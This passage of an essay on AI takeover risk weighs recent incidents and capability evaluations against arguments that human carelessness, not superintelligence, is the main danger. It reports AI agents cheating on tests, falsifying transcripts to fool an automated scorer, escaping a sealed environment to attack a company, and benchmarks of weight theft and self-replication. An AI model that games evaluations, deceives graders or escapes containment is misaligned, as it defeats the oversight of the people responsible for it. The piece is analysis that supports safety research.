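None of the incidents was an attempt at takeover. Claude was trying to complete the exercises it had been given, and the Hugging Face attack grew out of an effort to cheat on a test. Anthropic found no sign that Claude tried to conceal its actions. The OpenAI agents did falsify parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but as far as the investigators could tell, this was meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. An AI attempting a takeover would have every reason to hide from its supervisors. OpenAI took weeks to recognise what its agents were doing, even though they weren't hiding from its staff and were in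 a test of how well they could hack.

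## How close AI systems are to the abilities the scenarios need

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were good hackers, but a takeover would require much more than hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the scientific evidence on AI with contributions from more than 100 experts, lists conditions for losing control of AI. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, these include systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims that takeover becomes possible once AIs have a certain set of dangerous abilities. Whether a takeover would succeed also depends on the people and other AIs trying to stop it, but an AI that lacked the abilities would fail even against careless people.

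Most of the abilities are useful to an AI at two different levels.

| Ability | What skilled-human level allows | What needs superhuman skill |
|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work | Running a front company for months | Outplanning alert opponents for years |
| Cyberattack | Breaking into poorly defended networks | Staying hidden from defenders with equally good AI |
| Help with biological weapons | Helping malicious people use existing knowledge | Inventing a disease that nobody could survive or contain |
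| Self-replication | Running copies on rented or stolen computers | Surviving a determined worldwide search |
| AI research | Speeding up research that people direct | Pulling far ahead of every rival alone |
| Physical production | Running existing factories, given enough robots | Replacing industry with something like Sable's microscopic factories |

### Long tasks

A takeover would probably take months of work, so it matters how long a task an AI can finish without help. METR measures this with the time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. For the best models of early 2025, it was about 110 minutes.

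METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

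METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR couldn't determine the upper limit of its abilities. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

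Tenfold increases in task length aren't all equally difficult for AIs either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

The kind of task matters more than these statistical problems. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that they involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. An AI attempting a takeover would face opponents, and one mistake could expose it. A 50% success rate is enough for a thief who can try a thousand companies, but not for a takeover attempt that people would stop after its first failure. Witkin concludes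 that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI poses an existential risk. That goes too far, because an AI that couldn't finish an hour's work with clear instructions would be unlikely to manage a month's work without them.

METR has since tried harder to measure judgement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

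Real work is harder for AIs than most tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They succeed 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

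In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such company data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He makes a good case about current abilities, but the trend is less clear. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from only 23 per cent in March. The Russian technology site iXBT also reports a caution, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

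### Hacking and copying themselves

Hacking is the ability AI has most clearly reached. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. This made the test easier than attacking a well-run bank, but perhaps not much easier than attacking the organisations that failed to notice Claude's real break-ins.

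An escaped AI would also have to find computers, copy its weights onto them and keep the copies running. The institute's RepliBench, published in 2025, tests these steps separately. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of completing a task within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and steal weights from poorly protected servers, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

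Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind current models, so those obstacles are probably smaller now. An AI with one human accomplice could also ask that person to pass the identity check. Continuing to run is harder, because owners could take back stolen computers and rented ones cost money. An escaped copy would need an income or new computers to steal, and either would give people a chance to find it.

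### Help with biological weapons

The misuse argument depends on AI helping people do something they couldn't do otherwise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to teach themselves techniques like those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

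Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

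The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because only nine people completed the main tasks, and AI could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Participants struggled partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials, which newer models may do less often. The lack of practical skill is harder to fix, because keeping cells alive and uncontaminated takes practice however good the instructions are.

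We also can't learn much from the trial about the supervirus in the low-competence essay, because the AIs in that story do original science and their human sympathisers could include trained biologists. A fair test would give current models to people who already have laboratory experience.

### AI that improves AI

AI research is the ability that matters most to the superintelligence reading because, as Bostrom argues, an AI good enough at it could give itself the others. METR estimates, partly from test scores, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Since October 2025, according to the report as quoted by thezvi, those scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't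 the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though this figure is also very uncertain.

The speed-up may be smaller than it looks, because the scores come from tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public therefore learned very little from Anthropic's denial, since a company at 1.97 is in much the same position as one at 2.

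A doubled pace is still far from AI improving itself without people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes independently. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company wouldn't work 12 times as fast. If AI did half of a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would take 54 per cent of the original time, which is less than twice as fast.

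For improvement to sustain itself, each generation of AI has to speed up research by more than the next advance grows in difficulty. Suppose a new AI doubles the speed of research. If the next advance takes one and a half times as much work as the last, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time, and progress will accelerate. If it takes three times as much work, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down. One doubling of research speed is therefore consistent with either outcome. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

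AIs also still seem short of good research ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made more than 20 times faster. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent, so AI was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300, at best. Newer models may do better.

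OpenAI's researchers likewise credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last. Staff clearly value the agents. In a survey of 101 of them, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months to keep the agents.

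### Forecasts

Some forecasters expect AI to take over most of this research soon. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

Researchers as a group have been much more cautious. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That survey is three years old, and even people who follow AI closely have underestimated recent progress. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

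None of these is a forecast of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. An AI could automate AI research and still be mediocre at politics or war, at least until it used its research skills to improve itself. Whether it then became superintelligent would depend on how quickly further advances got harder, which nobody has measured well.

### Who runs the power stations

An AI could have every ability measured so far and still need people to keep its computers running. This is why the commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* wondered what a persuasive AI would do with power.

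AI depends heavily on people. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected failures had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Most were hardware problems, and people have to make and install replacements for broken parts. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys components from thousands of suppliers. In 2024 the world had more than 3 billion human workers and about 4.7 million industrial robots, most of which repeat a few fixed movements.

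An AI near human level that wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, because it would need people to keep the power stations running. A human terrorist may not care what happens to the power stations afterwards.

Depending on people would be less of a problem for an AI that wanted to rule them. Stalin also relied on other people to run power stations. An AI that controlled a government could keep engineers at work with wages and threats, and most of them would probably turn up because their families needed the electricity too. But they could also strike or sabotage the equipment, and the AI would not have completed a takeover while they could still regain control that way.

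Another commenter suggested that an AI could complete a takeover by seeming safe until people had built enough robots to replace them. Companies already want to build robots because they are profitable, but replacing most human workers would take years. Competent people could use that time to test the AI, develop rival systems and keep some essential industries under human control. Careless people would skip these precautions because the AI looked like a successful product.

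By the time the factories could run without people, the AI in charge of them might be far more capable than the one that began the plan. A superintelligence might also shorten the wait by inventing much better ways to make things. Nobody knows whether manufacturing has enough headroom, in Grace's sense, for an AI to replace the world's industry in a few months, and none of these tests measures that headroom.

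### What is no longer unrealistic

Computer Weekly reports that the International AI Safety Report, published in February, judged AI systems not yet capable of loss-of-control scenarios and found too little evidence to say when they might be. That still seems right about a takeover. But since July, there is no longer good reason to dismiss a scenario just because its AI agents escape a sealed environment, organise themselves in their hundreds and attack a company nobody had told them to attack, although a sceptic could reasonably have doubted this in February. The claim that AI can't speed up AI research is also out of date.

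Models now finish tasks that take people many hours, but Barak and Edelman's doubts about plans lasting for years are still reasonable. No test has run for years or included people determined to make the AI fail, and AIs remain poor at some of the judgement such a plan would need. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat, METR likewise concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

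The claims that still look most unrealistic are that current AI could improve itself into a superintelligence without people's help, or keep industry running after killing them. An AI could do serious damage without either ability, as Newport expects. To cause human extinction and survive it, an AI would need control of physical production, and people still do nearly all the manual work.

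## Whether reducing human weakness makes work on superintelligence unnecessary

If AI near human level can cause a catastrophe only when people are careless, the danger may be close, because careless people already exist. Harris and the low-competence essay use the premise this way. Other writers conclude from it that if we make people and institutions more careful, which is worth doing anyway, we can leave superintelligence aside. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates about AI risk, finds a similar argument among some optimists, who say that existential risk would come from losing control of AI rather than from its intelligence, and that we can avoid the risk because we can keep control.

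If an AI needs to exploit human weaknesses to cause harm, that can be a reason both to address AI risk urgently and to reduce those weaknesses. But reducing them would make work on superintelligence unnecessary only if it would stop all dangerous AIs, including superintelligent ones.

### The argument from human frailty

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the comforting conclusion from remarks that experts made in the press. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, for instance, blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype" about AI, and a researcher at RAND, an American research organisation, suggested that disaster might come slowly as existing problems got worse. Swoboda and colleagues don't claim that any of these experts would accept the whole argument, which has five steps:

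1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If that is true, we can minimise the risk by minimising the relevant frailties.
3. We can therefore minimise the risk in this way.
4. We have other reasons to spend money on reducing these frailties.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about AGI, superintelligence or AI takeover.

It follows that there is little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios. "Frailty" here includes poor reasoning, selfishness and the failings of whole organisations. For example, a designer might use bad training data, a user might trust a system too much, or a regulator might favour one company over the public.

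Step 5 is doubtful because people can work on two problems at once. Someone who wants to drop one has to show that doing both would take too many resources. Swoboda and colleagues add that we may need to study superintelligence to find out which human weaknesses matter. A company that requires two engineers to approve every change is safe from an AI that can persuade one person in 500, but perhaps not from one that can persuade almost anybody. The company can't tell whether two approvals are enough without thinking about the more persuasive AI.

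Whether step 1 is true depends on what counts as frailty. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers in different places who each do sensible work, but whose results are dangerous only when combined. A defender of the argument could say that the researchers' failure to talk to one another is also a frailty, but a definition that broad makes step 1 true but uninformative. If frailty means only neglecting the precautions Kraus listed, step 1 is informative, but it is false if Bostrom is right that a superintelligence could defeat people who took all of those precautions.

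Step 2 holds only if we remove all of the human weakness that a disaster needs, and people will probably become only somewhat less frail. The AI that could persuade one engineer in 500 had an 86 per cent chance of finding an accomplice among 1,000. If training halves the share of engineers it can persuade, it still has a 63 per cent chance.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that we can overcome some human weaknesses well enough. Some researchers argue that people cannot monitor AGI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most respected AI scientists, disagree so completely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If we get only one chance with a superintelligence, we can't learn from our mistakes.

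Step 4 is true but doesn't go far enough. A bank has good reason to reduce fraud, but it will stop when preventing another pound of fraud costs more than a pound, which is sensible for losses the bank can survive. If we made people more careful only as far as ordinary harms justified, we would probably stop well short of what an existential risk requires.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people were less careless, and that this is a good reason for regulation. The argument from human weakness fails because it also includes the claim that we need to do little else.

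### Tools and the minds that use them

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that every risk requires frailty. He argues that we should worry less about how clever a mind is and more about the tools it can use, such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology. A mind that can't communicate or move anything is harmless, and an asteroid could destroy civilisation without any mind being involved. Stalin, who was not superintelligent, used the Soviet security services to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, which Sotos says he couldn't have done in Switzerland.

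People already have dangerous tools, and software is making them easier to use. Sotos calls a program a savant if it greatly outperforms people in one or a few areas, and his examples include pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold. A superintelligence must excel at nearly everything, including biology, so he expects software that excels at biology to arrive first. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos finds this scenario consistent but thinks malicious people with savant software will be able to do the same thing sooner.

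Biotechnology worries him most because so many people may learn to misuse it. He counts only two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons. But more people keep learning how to alter viruses through medical research, and nobody wants that research to stop. Designing a plague partly means searching through an enormous number of possible genomes, and software is good at narrowing such searches. Software can help with vaccines too, but a virus may spread around the world before anyone has made and distributed one.

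Sotos claims that people with savant software will pose every threat that a superintelligence could, and sooner. But his own chart of threats lists new inventions only under superintelligence. He replies that a superintelligence wouldn't need to invent anything if we had left existing weapons unprotected. That is true, but it also means that inventions would matter more if we followed his advice and protected those weapons.

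### Three thousand biologists and one machine

Sotos supports his conclusion with a formula from an earlier paper, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He used it there to suggest that we may have found no alien civilisations because they destroy themselves soon after learning to engineer living things. In the formula, N is the number of actors who could end civilisation, and P is the chance that a given actor will do so in a given year. P covers every cause, including hatred, mental illness, gullibility and incompetence, so it partly measures human weakness.

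The chance that one actor does nothing terrible for a year is 1 − P. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them does so for y years is (1 − P) multiplied by itself N × y times. The median lifetime of civilisation is the number of years after which this chance has fallen to one half:

median lifetime = ln(0.5) ÷ (N × ln(1 − P)).

The more people who can end civilisation, the less difference one more equally dangerous actor makes. Suppose that 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any year. The median time until civilisation ends is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one biologist shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median would be 23 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

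This example assumes that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than a biologist, which people who fear superintelligence deny. Sotos therefore also considers a far more dangerous one. In a 2008 survey, researchers who study global catastrophes put the chance that superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5 per cent. Sotos assumes a 5 per cent chance each year that his superintelligence will end civilisation, which makes it as dangerous as 50,000 of his biologists.

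He doesn't work out how this machine would change the 231-year median, but adding it to the 3,000 biologists in his formula gives a median of about 13 years. The machine would shorten civilisation's median lifetime by about 218 years rather than 28 days. If all the biologists became harmless and the machine remained, the median would rise by only about nine months.

The same calculation gives different results for larger numbers of dangerous people, each still with a one-in-a-million chance per year:

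| Dangerous people | Median lifetime without the machine | Median lifetime with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

Sotos's conclusion is reasonable for the bottom row and badly wrong for the top one. One very dangerous actor, human or machine, can outweigh thousands of fairly safe ones, as his own example of billionaires shows. In 2021 the world had 2,755 people and families with at least $1 billion, a sum he thinks might pay for the staff and equipment to make a civilisation-ending plague. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the median time until one did would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15 per cent chance a year, it would be 4.2 years.

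Sotos also argues that "no superintelligence can bring more risk than humans leave open." If people already had a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. But his 3,000 biologists have only about a 6 per cent chance of doing so in that time, so a superintelligence could add much more. With his more dangerous machine, the chance rises to about 66 per cent.

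The table also suggests what would happen if people took his advice. If we start with 180,000 dangerous people and the machine, and better security reduces the number of people to 3,000, the median rises from 3 years to 13. Getting rid of the machine as well would then raise it to 231 years, whereas getting rid of the machine alone at the start would have raised it only from 3 years to 3.9. Sotos would then be right about which problem to tackle first, but solving it would make the machine matter much more. If making superintelligence safe takes decades, we can't wait to start until we have reduced the threat from biologists.

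### How many people are that dangerous

Sotos replies that 50,000 people able to end civilisation are a more likely and nearer threat than software that tries to kill everyone. His evidence is a search of the scientific literature, which found about 180,000 people who had written at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He uses this number as a rough guide to how many people have the necessary knowledge, though he says in his 2017 paper that far fewer were engineering artificial organisms.

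The figure of 180,000 is almost certainly too high an estimate of how many people could end civilisation today. If that many people had each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending it every year since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of lasting until now. Its survival is weak evidence against the figure, since nobody would be here to discuss it otherwise, but a more natural explanation than luck is that most of these scientists couldn't do it. Many of them presumably study plants or hereditary diseases and have never made a virus.

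Biologists' forecasts are also less alarming. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Sotos's 3,000 biologists also create a risk of 0.3 per cent a year, but that is the risk of ending civilisation, which would presumably take far more than 100,000 deaths.

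Superintelligence would still matter under the higher forecast of 1.5 per cent a year. Even on the unrealistic assumption that every epidemic with 100,000 deaths ended civilisation, the median time until civilisation ended would be about 46 years. Adding Sotos's dangerous machine would reduce it to about 10.

AI could increase the number of dangerous people without any superintelligence, as Sotos fears. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now do better than virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures. But the 2025 biology trial found no clear benefit for beginners. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. The danger also depends on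 P, the chance that each person who could cause a catastrophe does so, as well as on N, the number of such people. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the objection that developing a catastrophic technology doesn't necessarily make anyone likely to use it.

The dangerous machine Sotos describes may never exist, as he says, but it deserves attention even if it is unlikely. With a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, it would add as much expected yearly risk as 3,000 biologists even if it had only a 6 per cent chance of existing. To match 30,000 biologists, it would need a 60 per cent chance. Superintelligence was also easier to treat as remote when Sotos was writing in 2021, because AI contributed much less to AI research than it does now.

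### When the actors aren't independent

The formula also assumes that actors behave independently. The number of dangerous people matters much less if they would all act at the same time. Suppose that one event, perhaps a particular kind of war, would lead all 3,000 biologists to release a plague, that nothing else would, and that the event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any year. Each biologist is as dangerous as before, but together they are no more dangerous than one, and the median lifetime rises to about 690,000 years.

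AI could create dependence of this kind. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that important institutions may fail together if they rely on the same models. A superintelligence might also change how dangerous everyone else is. If it taught another 27,000 people to make a plague, it would cut the median from 231 years to 23, but anyone who counted it as one more biologist would expect it to shorten the median by only 28 days. It might instead take weapons away from everyone else to protect itself. Sotos could answer that savant software will teach people to make plagues first. He may be right, but then he should expect the number of dangerous people to depend on what AI companies release.

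Sotos also treats the collapse of civilisation as equivalent to extinction, but he defines collapse as a profound loss of technology, which many people could survive. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as existential only if people permanently lose the means to preserve or rebuild a worthwhile future. If one plague in ten caused that permanent loss, 3,000 biologists would pose as much existential risk as 300 whose plagues always caused it. A hostile superintelligence might be more likely to make a collapse permanent, because it could still be there when the survivors tried to rebuild.

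### Protecting the tools

Sotos's practical advice is better than his case for ignoring superintelligence. He wants us to assume the worst about whoever might use a dangerous tool and limit how much harm the tool can do. The United States has spent decades making it hard for anyone to launch its nuclear weapons without authorization. A lock on a missile helps whether the person trying to launch it is a terrorist, a bribed officer or someone deceived by an AI.

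He thinks this could work even against a superintelligence, because making physical things takes time however clever the AI is. An AI might think of a perfect plan within minutes and still need seven billion doses of a smallpox virus that resists vaccines. People could stop the plan while the doses were being made. Swoboda and colleagues, in their reply to the checkpoints argument, expect a superintelligence to reach protected weapons by hacking. That is a good reason to choose protections that software can't switch off, such as a physical key, rather than to leave the weapons unprotected.

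Synthetic DNA is a current example. Companies make DNA to order, and scientists have known for more than 20 years how to reconstruct viruses from it. In June 2026 the signatories of an open letter asked the US Congress to require these companies to screen their orders. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make the DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, but someone planning a plague could still order from one that doesn't.

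Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) lists Sayash Kapoor among the signatories. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the view that AI is likely to become superintelligent, while Anthropic's chief executive, who also signed, wants the whole industry to slow down. Signatories don't have to agree about superintelligence to support screening, since screening would make it harder for a malicious student, a terrorist group or an escaped AI to produce a plague.

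Other tools are much harder to protect. Sotos counts words as tools because a speech or a pamphlet can start a war, but no government could screen every sentence an AI writes. Money and electricity are also useful to an AI, and they are hard to restrict because everyone else needs them. Sabien's superintelligence doesn't have to steal its tools, because people have put it in charge of them. Screening DNA orders would do little good if the company let an AI decide which orders to accept and that same AI was trying to obtain the virus.

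## What each reading implies for alignment research

Most research matters more on one reading than on the other, although screening DNA orders makes sense whether the danger comes from a superintelligence or from a careless laboratory. If a superintelligence would defeat even competent people, our safety depends almost entirely on its goals. If AI near human level could succeed only against people who respond poorly, a good response would also make us much safer.

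### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone builds a capable misaligned AI, and a 60 per cent chance that people would respond poorly to it. On the superintelligence reading, their response makes no difference, so if such an AI leads to catastrophe 90 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent.

On the human-weakness reading, suppose catastrophe follows half the time after a poor response, but only 5 per cent of the time after a good one. The risk is then

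0.2 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 6.4 per cent.

Researchers could try to halve the chance of misalignment or the chance of a poor response.

| | Risk at the start | Misalignment halved | Poor response halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe follows whatever people do | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Catastrophe mostly follows a poor response | 6.4% | 3.2% | 3.7% |

Halving misalignment halves the risk in both rows, so alignment research is valuable even to someone who never expects a superintelligence. Halving poor responses reduces the risk almost as much in the bottom row but not at all in the top one. Someone who gave the two rows equal odds would start with a risk of 12.2 per cent. Halving misalignment would reduce it to 6.1 per cent, while halving poor responses would reduce it only to 10.9 per cent.

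That doesn't settle which improvement to fund, because the two may cost different amounts. Nobody knows how to halve the chance of misalignment, but some ways of responding better are cheap, such as stopping a test when an alarm goes off.

The example also treats the two chances as independent, which they probably aren't, since careless people are more likely to build a misaligned AI. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes a bug at OpenAI that reversed the reward a model received in training. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write the most explicit text it could. The team was asleep and didn't find out until training had finished.

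Better procedures would have both prevented that misalignment and improved the response to it. Suppose a change that halves poor responses also cuts the chance of misalignment from 20 to 15 per cent. The risk then falls to 13.5 per cent in the top row and 2.8 per cent in the bottom row, where the change now reduces risk more than halving misalignment alone would.

The table doesn't cover misuse. A terrorist with an obedient AI or a general with loyal AI soldiers can do harm without any misalignment, so halving misalignment would not reduce either risk.

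### If superintelligence is the danger

Developers mostly train AI to do what people approve of, and Wen and colleagues showed that people can approve of wrong answers even from small models. The problem would be much worse with a superintelligence, because people might be unable to judge its work no matter how long they spent on it.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute describe tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether we can learn anything about a stronger model from a safety test on a weak one. The researchers see two main ways to train AIs to do such tasks well.

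One approach is to train an AI on tasks that people can check and rely on it to behave equally well on tasks they can't. A student who solves practice problems honestly may go on to do honest research, but we would have to predict this, since we couldn't check the research. Another approach is scalable oversight. For instance, if an AI could divide the design of a power station into small enough parts, someone who can't check the whole design might be able to check each valve.

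Researchers could also study what happens inside a model, so that they don't have to rely on its answers. If they could reliably recognise a plan to deceive them, it would matter less how convincing the deception was. The failure of the detection method in Wen and colleagues' study suggests that they can't do this yet.

Theory matters more if the risk arguments depend on superintelligence than if they depend on human weakness, because nobody can run experiments on an AI that doesn't exist. A proof that a training method works for an arbitrarily capable AI would be very valuable, but it would rest on assumptions about how the AI's human supervisors behave, and those assumptions may be false.

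Delay would give researchers more time for all of this. It could also help on the human-weakness reading if people used the time to become more careful. One reader of the low-competence essay observes that people who take human incompetence seriously tend to want a pause. The reader adds that someone could expect incompetence and look for other remedies, but hardly anyone does.

### If human weakness is the danger

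Many of those remedies are fairly mundane. A company could automatically stop training when a model's behaviour changes sharply overnight, or require staff to rehearse a shutdown. It could let outside auditors choose which records to examine, and restrict what an untrusted AI can do so that misjudging it does less damage. Governments could protect power grids and laboratories against intruders of every kind. None of these measures requires a theory of superintelligence, and the low-competence essay suggests that studying disasters caused by foolish mistakes would help us find cheap precautions.

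Persuasion is harder to guard against. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* proposes that outside researchers test whether models tell the truth and publicise any lies widely enough to reach governments. Officials who caught an AI lying could tell its developer, which might be easier to convince than colleagues who already believed the lie. The developer could then retrain the model. According to the essay, training AIs to seek the truth in general is less promising, because an AI that still lies after safety training has presumably already resisted something similar.

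AI companies disagree about whether to treat persuasion as one of the most serious risks. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, which covered persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI reserved the highest level of persuasion risk for an AI that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. It dropped the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

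In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations.

OpenAI's decision is reasonable if the main worry is propaganda, which usually does its damage slowly enough for people to respond. It is harder to defend if the worry is an AI that persuades someone to let it out. But OpenAI's old threshold wouldn't have helped much there either, because it covered only an AI that could persuade almost anyone, and an AI trying to get out might need only one accomplice. DeepMind's threshold concerns people who misuse a model, so it doesn't directly address a model that manipulates its own supervisors. A company that took the human-weakness reading seriously would measure how often its AI could get its own staff to break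 a rule.

### How debate works

Debate, a form of scalable oversight, matters on both readings. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for AIs that know more than the people supervising them, but it works only if those people are good at judging arguments. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell therefore asked psychologists and other social scientists to study the people who judge debates.

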